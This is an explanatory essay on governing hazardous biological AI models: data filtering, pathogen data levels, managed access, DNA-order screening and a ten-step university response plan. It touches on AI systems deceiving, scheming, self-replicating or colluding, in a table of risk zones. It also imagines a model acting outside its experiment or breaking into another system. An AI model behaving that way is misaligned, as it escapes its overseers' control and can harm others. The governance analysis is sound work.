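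Most safeguards can be removed once a model is released. A company can put a filter between its hosted model and the public, but someone who runs their own copy can delete the filter. Developers can also train a language model to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can often undo this cheaply, as Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*.

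Open weights also have advantages. Other groups can check the model, adapt it to their own problem and keep using it after the original lab has lost interest. A hospital can run it on patient data without sending the data outside the hospital. A lab that restricts its model gives up some of these advantages, and the extent of the loss depends on the restriction.

| Option | Who can use the model | What the lab can change later | Main cost |
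|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone | Nothing about existing copies | No control over misuse |
| Open weights, trained on filtered data | Anyone, but the model starts out weaker in the filtered area | Nothing about existing copies | Honest researchers in that area get a weaker model too |
| Hosted access | Anyone, through the lab's server | Filters and limits, or the lab can switch it off | Computing, upkeep, and users who must send in their data |
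| Managed access | People whom somebody has checked | Everything if the model stays on a server, little if users get copies | Checking applicants, and turning some away |
| No release | The lab | Everything | Nobody else can test the model or build on it |

The last three options may also bring the weights under export control, which open release would not.

Developers of risky biological tools have mostly chosen the first row, including those behind eight of the 13 "Red" tools in the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools (2025), by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Steph Guerra, who led a later RAND report, worries more about open tools and data, including those from universities and research institutes, than about drug companies' tools and data, which are mostly private. But she thinks "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", according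 to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). If she is right, decisions about models developed in the next few years matter more than the models already released.

### Leaving the dangerous data out

Data filtering is an attempt to keep the advantages of open weights by removing hazardous material before training, so that the model never learns it. The best-known biological example is Evo 2, released in February 2025. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as people and plants). They wanted to "preempt the use of Evo for the development of bioweapons" (quoted in Euronews, 2026). They kept the genomes of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, which is why the Stanford team could use the Evo family to design new ones.

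To test the filter's effect, the developers measured how well Evo 2 predicted the sequences of excluded viruses. They also compared its predictions of which mutations a viral protein can tolerate with published laboratory results. It did badly on both tests. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) treats this as early evidence that data on human viruses is an important ingredient in any model that could design a dangerous virus. The filter also limits useful research, because Evo 2 as released gives little help to a group that wants to predict how a virus will escape a vaccine.

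It was unclear whether the filter had caused the low scores, because nobody had trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, and the model might have been poor at these viruses anyway. It was also unclear how long the protection would last once other people had the weights. Some of the Bloomfield team later trained Evo 2 further and found that its performance improved on the viruses its developers had left out of the training data. The group at Princeton and Scale AI that examined the model also found that the filter had limited effect.

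### Filtered and unfiltered models side by side

Maiwald and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, made the missing comparison in an October 2026 study. They trained protein models from scratch in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the design of ESM-2, the family that many academic models build on. At each size, they trained one model on the full data and others on filtered versions. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, and the widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives. At the largest size, they used only the two widest filters because of the cost. They then tested how well the models could fill in hidden parts of proteins, rank mutations by their effect, and predict which parts of a folded protein touch each other.

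Filtering worked as intended, at least in the larger models. In the mutation test, a score of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation to the truth. Removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the largest model's average score by 0.124 on 31 sets of viral measurements and hardly changed it on 186 non-viral sets.

The effect grew with model size because the filtered models improved much less on viral proteins as they got larger. From the smallest model to the largest, the viral score rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and by 0.071 for the filtered ones, or 36% as much (95% interval 13% to 60%). On non-viral proteins, both gained about 0.23.

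In the models with 650 million parameters, a narrow filter that removed 0.11% of the training entries increased the error in predicting viral sequences by 0.102, in the study's units. A broader filter that removed 4.8% increased it by 0.161. A developer could therefore get more than 60% of the effect while removing about a fortieth as much data.

However, the averages hide how unevenly filtering affected different viral families. More than three-quarters of the largest model's decline in predicting viral sequences came from one family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. In the mutation test, performance on some other families barely declined. Filtering can only remove abilities the model would otherwise have learned, and ESM-2 models were never very good at viruses.

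The protection also didn't last, because further training with a modest amount of computing restored nearly all of the lost performance at every model size. Larger models took more computing to restore, so filtering might become a serious obstacle in much larger ones, but most academic biology models are small. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering "does not by itself constitute a robust safeguard" and that developers may also need to control access to the model or the data.

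These results come from one family of models, with one training run per model. The runs were shorter than ESM-2's own, which probably made the filter look weaker than it would after a run of that length. The study measured the models' skill with viral proteins, and nobody yet has a good way to estimate the risk of harm from that skill. The team thought its main conclusion might be hazardous, but published it because other developers need to know that filtering isn't enough. It withheld the weights, the filtered data and the code for further training.

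Studies of language models have found similar results. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data. The model's accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell by 33% relative to chance, but it kept its useful abilities. In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), researchers filtered biological material out of the training data of open-weight language models. This protection withstood far more additional training than other safeguards had.

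Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter would cost little at today's prices for someone who had suitable data and knew how to train a model. Stephen Casper therefore went too far when he said, in the University of Oxford's announcement of the filtering work, that the model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". Filtering still stops people who have neither the data nor the knowledge, and a lab that was going to release its weights anyway loses little by filtering.

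Some developers are trying to confine dangerous knowledge to one part of a model so that they can remove that part before release. A single training run then produces both a full version for trusted users and a reduced version for everyone else. Filtering the training data can't produce both versions from one run.

None of this helps the student much. Her group's measurements contain no toxins, so she has nothing to filter. If the ability comes from the public model she started with, somebody would have to retrain it without toxins, which is far beyond her budget. The result for viruses also may not hold for toxins, because many toxins are close relatives of harmless proteins, and a model might learn about the toxins from those proteins.

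### Controlling the data

Because academic biology models are so cheap to copy, it may be better to protect the data than the weights. The October study gives some support for this, because its models had to be trained on a family of viruses to perform well on it, and training on other families helped little.

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in February 2026, proposes restricting a narrow set of pathogen data. Each developer currently has to guess which data to leave out. Jassi Pannu, the senior author, said there is "no expert-backed guidance on which data poses meaningful risks", Euronews reported. The companion paper by Bloomfield and colleagues sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels. The name imitates laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are unrelated.

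| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biology | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with a record of who used what |
| 2 | Traits such as host range and survival outside the body, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Proof of identity as well |
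| 3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease, and resist immunity or treatment | Approval of each use, inside a secure computing environment |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the natural strains | Screening in advance, with the closest monitoring |

The student's enzyme measurements would be at level 0. So would data on toxins, since levels 1 to 4 cover only viruses.

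At the top two levels, researchers would work in a "trusted research environment". They would send their code to the data, which never leaves, and somebody would check the results before releasing them. England's OpenSAFELY system already handles health records this way. Models trained on the most hazardous data would have to stay inside the environment too. But nobody has yet run such an environment for large-scale AI training, which would need far more computing power than a health database does.

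Under the proposal, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. Investigators would use the board's rules to classify their data before collecting it, and a local or regional committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline. The board would review the most worrying kinds of experiment itself. Scientists could appeal to a neutral body, and the rules would bind privately funded labs as well as those with federal grants. Bloomfield and colleagues don't want the National Institutes of Health to run the system permanently, because a funder isn't neutral about the research it pays for, but they would accept it as a stopgap if Congress were slow to act.

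The proposal has less backing than some reports suggest. After the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers endorsed a general appeal for some system of data controls. A much smaller group later proposed the framework, with its five levels. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) incorrectly reports that the more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework itself.

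The controls would apply only to new data, and a great deal of viral data is already public. This limits what the scheme could achieve for the lower levels, since the sequences of most known viruses can already be downloaded. It matters less for the higher levels, because experiments that link a virus's genes to its behaviour are expensive and laboratories will run many more of them.

The levels also rest on the assumption, not yet fully tested, that a model needs data about a dangerous trait to predict it. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that some models predict how well a virus will do from its sequence alone. If that works well enough, most of the data that matters is at level 1 or already public, and they would have to redraw the levels. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) adds that the most competitive AI systems start from enormous amounts of general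 data, so broad exclusions could also hold back useful models.

Restrictions could do the most harm in an epidemic. The proposal would lift them during an outbreak, but *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, argues that a panel probably could not act in time. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories were studying how it bound to human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine candidates. The World Health Organization did not declare a pandemic until March. Much of that early research would probably have been at level 3 or 4, so a panel would have had to decide whether to release it before anyone knew how serious the virus was.

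Even a well-chosen committee would not easily overcome that objection. An automatic rule would be faster. For example, restrictions on data about any virus newly found in people could lapse, and return only if the board votes to restore them. The drawback is that the most sensitive data would be open just when interest in it was greatest.

### Managed access in practice

NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the models themselves. The developer rates the tool's risk, decides who counts as a legitimate user at that level of risk, and checks applicants' identities. NTI encourages developers to keep the tool on a secure server and let approved users send requests to it. This is safer than giving out copies, which can be leaked or stolen. A lab that runs the server can also limit the number of requests and close accounts.

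The most instructive working example is a Microsoft-led study of AI-designed proteins and DNA screening, published in *Science* in October 2025. The researchers used openly available AI tools to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins on a computer. Once fixed, the screening software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

The researchers published their findings but gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality. Conditions are stricter for more hazardous material, so somebody who needs only a summary doesn't receive working software. The arrangement also provides for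 releasing material once it is no longer dangerous, and for a successor if IBBIS closes. It is roughly what the US biosecurity board wished for when it considered the bird flu papers.

A third party is better suited than the lab to vet applicants for access. The student's supervisor could judge whether an applicant's project made sense, but some applicants would be his competitors. The university's research office could confirm that an applicant works where she claims to, but it couldn't tell a sensible protein project from a pretext. IBBIS is neutral and has the expertise, but it can't vet applicants for every academic model that raises concern.

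Most labs can afford to run a server. Maiwald and colleagues assume that an H100, a powerful graphics processor, costs $4 an hour, so running one all year costs about $35,000 (4 × 24 × 365). A small protein model could use something cheaper and run only when asked. Checking applicants takes more work. If 200 people apply in a year and each check takes an hour, someone spends five working weeks on it. A service that depends on the student will also probably stop working soon after she graduates. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform with the secure environments that hazardous data would need, because small labs could not afford their own.

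Checks on applicants can easily become unfair. An independent researcher has no employer to vouch for her, and a start-up may have no biosafety officer. In the United States, the committees that control access to human genetic data can take months, scientists have complained that some decisions look arbitrary, and an appeal is difficult or impossible. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, NTI's summary of its framework, calls for criteria that are "transparent, defensible, and consistently applied". A lab can also reduce the number of people it has to vet. The student could let anybody use a web page that predicts an enzyme's stability but rejects proteins closely related to known toxins, and vet only the few people who wanted the weights.

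Managed access may not stay effective for long either. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) raises the possibility that general-purpose AI agents will eventually approximate the restricted tools. Withholding weights is worthwhile now because of the effort an outsider would need to rebuild the model. An agent that can read the model's paper, find similar data and train a new model would remove most of that effort.

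### Screening DNA orders

Making most biological designs requires buying DNA or printing it on a benchtop machine. Companies that sell DNA can compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins, and check who the customer is. A lab deciding whether to release a model should know how well this screening works, because it will still be in place after the weights are released.

In the United States, screening of DNA and RNA orders used to depend largely on suppliers vouching for themselves. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy that adds independent checks and penalties. Anyone with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from approved "Adherent Suppliers". According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, those suppliers must verify their customers,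 send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA) through an approved screener, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a screener hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and test the screeners. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the health department will publish the list of suppliers. A university whose researcher buys from the wrong company could lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, so purchasing offices have reason to learn the list.

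Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, and Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed it, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a news report in *Science*. But Esvelt finds some key terms vague and thinks determined people could still get around the checks. Gigi Gronvall notes that, for machines already in laboratories, the policy only encourages manufacturers to take them back, and that people can alter an organism without ordering synthetic DNA. NIST has a lot to do in a short time, and its funding for the work is not assured.

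The largest gap is that private companies, privately funded labs and individuals don't have to use approved suppliers. Many suppliers may screen everybody because one system is simpler, but a firm with no federally funded customers saves money by not screening. NTI wants Congress to close the gap in 2027 by combining two bipartisan bills, and to have NIST test the screeners against AI-designed sequences. The policy also doesn't apply abroad, though *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep American customers. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own efforts.

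How much a lab can rely on screening depends on what its model does. The student's model ranks variants of existing proteins, and a toxin with a few changes still looks very much like the original to screening software. A model that designs proteins with no close natural relatives gives the software less to recognise, as the Microsoft-led study found. In either case, the policy comes into force in stages and won't fully apply until October 2027, so weights released this winter would be available before then.

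## What should a university's response plan contain?

A university can settle beforehand most questions about whom a researcher should ask for help, what to lock away and when to tell others. Its response plan needs only two or three pages, but it should name people and set deadlines. It should cover every department, because a linguist fine-tuning a chatbot might be the next to discover a hazardous capability. It also needs a simple trigger. For example, researchers could follow the plan whenever a model does surprisingly well on a test of hazardous ability, gives help that could contribute to serious harm, or acts on a computer outside the experiment.

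The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) comes closest to an international model. WHO calls scientists the first line of control because they design the work, and research institutions the second because they employ the scientists. Governments set the standards. Funders can attach conditions to grants, and publishers can remove parts of a paper or withhold it if a risk assessment finds that wide publication would be dangerous. The framework gives each group a six-step checklist: collect information about the risks, agree on values and goals, identify who else is involved, choose measures, carry them out, and review the results.

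Biology is a sensible field to borrow from. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes biology's rules on dual-use research of concern as the most technically mature attempt to govern dangerous capabilities by thresholds. But WHO's checklists mainly help people plan and review research, so a response plan also needs to cover what someone should do immediately after seeing an alarming result.

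### Ten steps

| Step | Who decides | By when | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pause the tests | Whoever sees the result | At once | The US policy of July 2026, under which investigators must halt possible DGOF research |
| 2. Secure the weights and outputs | The supervisor, with the cluster's manager | The same day | WHO's checklist for institutions, which covers access to sensitive information |
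| 3. Record what happened | The person who found it | The same day | The form for reporting flaws proposed by Longpre and colleagues |
| 4. Tell the named contact | The finder or the supervisor | Within 24 hours | The contact person and 24-hour rule in the July 2026 policy |
| 5. Form a decision group | The contact | Within 3 working days | Germany's KEFs and RAND's expert panel |
| 6. Check the finding | The group sets the test, and someone outside the lab repeats it | Within 2 weeks | The advisory board of the Hong trial |
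| 7. Clear any sharing | The export control officer | Before controlled details reach an outsider, or a foreign colleague inside the university | Export control law |
| 8. Notify outsiders | The group | Within 2 working days of confirming the finding | Coordinated disclosure, as O'Brien and colleagues adapted it |
| 9. Decide on publication and release | The supervisor for the paper, the group for the weights | Within 30 days, with a date for review | RAND's forms and Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk zones |
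| 10. Review the case | The contact and the group | After 6 months | The last step of WHO's checklists |

The precedents support individual steps, but the sequence as a whole is a new and untested proposal. The deadlines are also new and untested, except the 24-hour one, which comes from a rule about biological agents.

Pausing means stopping the tests that could produce more hazardous output while the rest of the project continues. The contact could be the biosafety officer or someone in the research office. Which office they belong to matters less than whether they answer the phone and have a deputy who covers their absences. If a model has broken into someone else's system, the lab should call the system's owner first, then the contact.

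A group of five is probably enough: the contact, an expert on the hazard, a machine-learning researcher, the export control officer and a senior academic from another department. The supervisor and the student should present the evidence but not vote, because both have an interest in the outcome.

The group should be able to hold back the model's weights for 30 days, and longer only if the head of research agrees in writing. It should only advise on the paper, so that the researchers remain free to publish, as the fundamental research exclusion requires.

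Universities can start from the sample safety and security framework that METR (2025) has put in the public domain. It describes a hypothetical frontier company and draws mainly on the EU's code of practice, so a university would have to cut most of it.

### Shanghai's zones

The ninth step requires a way to turn a test result into a decision about release. METR's list of twelve policies covers only AI developers, so it can't show how many universities have internal rules.

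Shanghai AI Laboratory, a public research institute, has adapted the companies' approach. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* covers misuse, loss of control, accidents and wider effects on society. For the main dangers, it sets a "red line", an outcome the laboratory considers intolerable, and a "yellow line", an early warning. A model in the green zone can go into routine use with monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and one in the red zone must be suspended until its developers have reduced the risk. The laboratory assigns a model to a zone by considering where people will use it, who or what might cause harm, and what the model can do.

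Companies mostly apply their frameworks to their own models. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) instead reports tests of 18 models from seven other developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. No model crossed a red line. The lab could not stop any of those developers from releasing a model, so it was in much the same position as an academic group testing a hosted model.

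| Risk area | Result in July 2025 | Updated in February 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No model crossed the yellow line | Yes |
| Biological and chemical risks | Most models might be in the yellow zone | No |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models in the yellow zone | Yes |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Yes |
| Uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line | Yes |
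| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Yes |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned | No |

Such placements go out of date quickly. In its February update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) still reported that models consistently failed hacking challenges that required long planning. By that summer, Anthropic's Mythos was finding and exploiting flaws in major software. The update also left out biology and chemistry, where the first report had been least certain. A university should put an expiry date on every "green" decision and allow its group to answer "we can't tell", in which case it should treat the model as yellow until the next review.

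Version 2.0 of the framework followed in July 2026. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, adapt it for models that anyone can download. They work at Concordia AI, which co-wrote version 2.0, and at Z.AI, a company that grew out of Tsinghua University. They point out that the yellow-zone measures in version 2.0, such as checking users' identities and filtering what goes in and out, work only while the developer controls access. Their main changes are:

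- An open-weight model counts as crossing a threshold at a lower level of ability than a hosted one.
- Before release, the developer tests what the model can do after somebody has deliberately fine-tuned it for harm.
- In the yellow zone, the developer releases the model in stages or only to approved users.
- The developer repeats the relevant tests after any material change to the training data, the method, the tools the model can use or the form of release.

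Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in August 2026. It first let selected security partners test the model, then gave other users access through its servers, and finally released the weights. This account comes from the company's own statement, so it shows that a staged release is feasible but not how much harm it prevented.

Tse and colleagues wrote for general-purpose models near the frontier, so the student's protein model is outside their scope. The university could still use the zones for it, but would have to set the boundaries between them itself.

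### The student's case, from day 0 to month 6

Suppose the student's university had such a plan on the day she saw her score. The people and numbers here are invented.

On day 0, she cancels two queued benchmark runs, keeps the score and lets the computer discard the ranked list. Her supervisor closes the weights folder to everyone except the two of them. She writes half a page on which model she tested, how she tested it, and who has had access. The code stays online because people have already copied it and removing it would only attract attention.

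On day 1, the supervisor calls the contact. The cluster's logs show that three of the forty people with access had opened the folder and one had copied the weights to a laptop. He deletes them that afternoon.

On day 3, the decision group meets for 40 minutes and agrees on a pass mark before anyone runs another test. The benchmark scores a perfect ranking as 1 and a useless one as 0, and the group decides that a lead of 0.05 over the best open model would matter. The toxicologist is German, so the export control officer confirms that she can see a small sample of rankings without a licence.

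**By day 12**, the machine-learning researcher has removed every test protein with a close relative in the lab's own measurements. The student's score falls from 0.61 to 0.55, but the best open model scores 0.47, so her lead of 0.08 is above the threshold. The toxicologist thinks the rankings might save a trained biochemist a few weeks and would be no use to anyone who can't already make proteins.

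**On day 14,** the group puts the model in the yellow zone. It advises the supervisor to submit the paper without the benchmark, and it holds back the weights. The export control officer classifies the weights as EAR99, so the Brazilian student can use them again. The contact sends a one-page description, without rankings, to a government institute and an organisation that works on DNA screening.

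**Day 21.** The student submits her paper on time.

By month 3, the head of research has extended the hold twice. The government institute hasn't replied, but the screening organisation says its software already catches variants this close to known toxins. The student writes a short second paper that reports the benchmark result in general terms. She also sets up a web page that predicts enzyme stability and rejects relatives of known toxins.

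**Month 5.** A company releases an open model that scores 0.54.

In month 6, the group meets again and disagrees about releasing the weights. The student's model now leads what is public by only 0.01, so releasing them would seem to add almost nothing. But the model still leads what was public on day 0 by 0.08, and the machine-learning researcher objects that small increases add up, as Tse and colleagues also warn. The group keeps the weights private for another year because nine of the eleven people who asked for them only wanted stability predictions, which the web page provides. It sends the other two applicants to a third party for checks.

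The case has taken 74 hours of staff time. The student has lost eleven working days, so the university extends her funding by a month. The cluster's manager changes the default so that other groups cannot open new folders.

### If a company hosts the model, or it is already public

When a company hosts the model, the lab needs to secure only its own prompts and outputs, because the company holds the weights. The lab should stop testing sooner than it would with a model it runs itself, because each new attempt creates more harmful text and may look like misuse to the company. Its record should include the exact model version and the time of each test.

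The lab should then reproduce the result once or twice and report it to the company within two or three days. The full check can wait, because the company can do it faster. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) argues generally for dividing responsibility according to each party's actual control over a model.

The university's decision group mostly has to decide what to publish and when. It could give the company 90 days to fix the problem, a common period in software security, and approach a government institute on day 30 if the company hasn't replied. If there is still no fix on day 90, the group has to judge whether publishing would push the company to act or mainly help attackers.

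A university has less time and fewer options if the model is already public. If the lab released it, the lab can take down the files, ask the hosting site how many people downloaded them, and write to the users it knows. The notice should be accurate and unremarkable, for instance that the lab has withdrawn this version for review. Tse and colleagues accept that others, such as hosting sites, have to respond if a released model turns out to belong in the red zone. They also accept that restrictions on use often disappear when people upload modified versions.

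The check should therefore take days instead of two weeks and involve as few people as possible. The first outsiders the university tells should be those who can build a defence, such as DNA suppliers or software maintainers.

### Sharing the work and paying for it

If a university gets only one serious case every two years, its decision group will have little practice. Some countries already pool biosecurity expertise nationally. WHO describes France's national advisory council on biosecurity, created in 2015, and a Dutch office that serves as an information centre for the government and research institutions. Several universities could together set up a similar office for AI, with a few permanent staff, a list of experts on call and a secure computer for tests.

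Such an office has no established price. Kraprayoon and colleagues' budget for a national coordinator comes to about $530,000 a year per staff member, including all costs. At that rate, a three-person office would cost about $1.6 million a year, or $80,000 for each of 20 universities. If each university sent it two cases a year, each case would cost $40,000. Universities could probably run the office for less, since their experts already have salaries.

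Computing would be a small part of the cost. One powerful graphics processor costs $35,000 a year, or $1,750 per university if 20 share it. Paying someone to keep the machine isolated and up to date would probably cost more. Universities that compete with one another may hesitate to send unpublished results to a shared office, so the office would need strict confidentiality rules and reviewers from outside the submitting lab's specialty.

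Funders can get response plans in place faster than universities acting alone. WHO reports that the Wellcome Trust and two British research councils already require grant holders to comply with rules on risk, and that the European Commission asks applicants to consider an independent ethics adviser or a security officer. WHO also suggests that funders pay for staff with the right expertise. For AI projects, a short grant condition could require anyone who trains a model on the grant to name the university's contact, and let them spend part of the money on hazard tests. Without that money, the smallest groups would find the condition hardest to meet.

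### Burden, freedom and blame

A lab of four people can't go through ten steps for every odd benchmark score, and the plan shouldn't require it. The contact can close most cases over the phone. If a university gets 20 reports a year, and 16 take half an hour each while four take 40 hours each, the total is 168 hours, or about a month of one person's time. Tse and colleagues also recommend lighter checks for models well below the frontier, although general ability is a poor guide to how hazardous a narrow biological model is.

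Some academics will see any hold on releasing a model's weights as an attack on their freedom. British institutions are already subject to stricter controls in genetic engineering, where the law requires an internal committee that can refuse permission for an experiment. But that committee deals with organisms that could escape from a building, and releasing weights is closer to publishing. A hold should therefore have an expiry date and a route of appeal, and the university should let it lapse if it can't give reasons for extending it.

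The objection that the group may lack the expertise to decide is harder to answer. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) acknowledges that no international standard exists for weighing the risks and benefits of dual-use research. Two competent groups could reach opposite decisions about the same model. Including a machine-learning researcher in the group helps, as does recording what the members could not judge. A shared office would gradually build a record of past cases that no single university is likely to have.

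If the university delays a student's work, it should pay for the delay. On a stipend of $40,000 a year, three more months cost $10,000, which a university can afford far more easily than a student can. Students should also be able to go directly to the contact if their supervisor would rather not report a finding. The university needs confidential reporting that protects both the person who raises a concern and the person accused, which WHO's checklists for governments and companies include.

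The plan could also discourage groups from testing their models, as a badly drafted federal rule could. The university can promise not to discipline anyone who reports in good faith, but it can't waive the penalties in the July 2026 policy. It can make testing more normal by asking every group that releases a model to list the hazard tests it ran, and by accepting "none" at first.

The university can also publish an anonymized summary of its cases each year, including the false alarms. Few governments collect such information. The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. If a university has 200 groups training models and its contact hears nothing for two years, the contact should start calling them.
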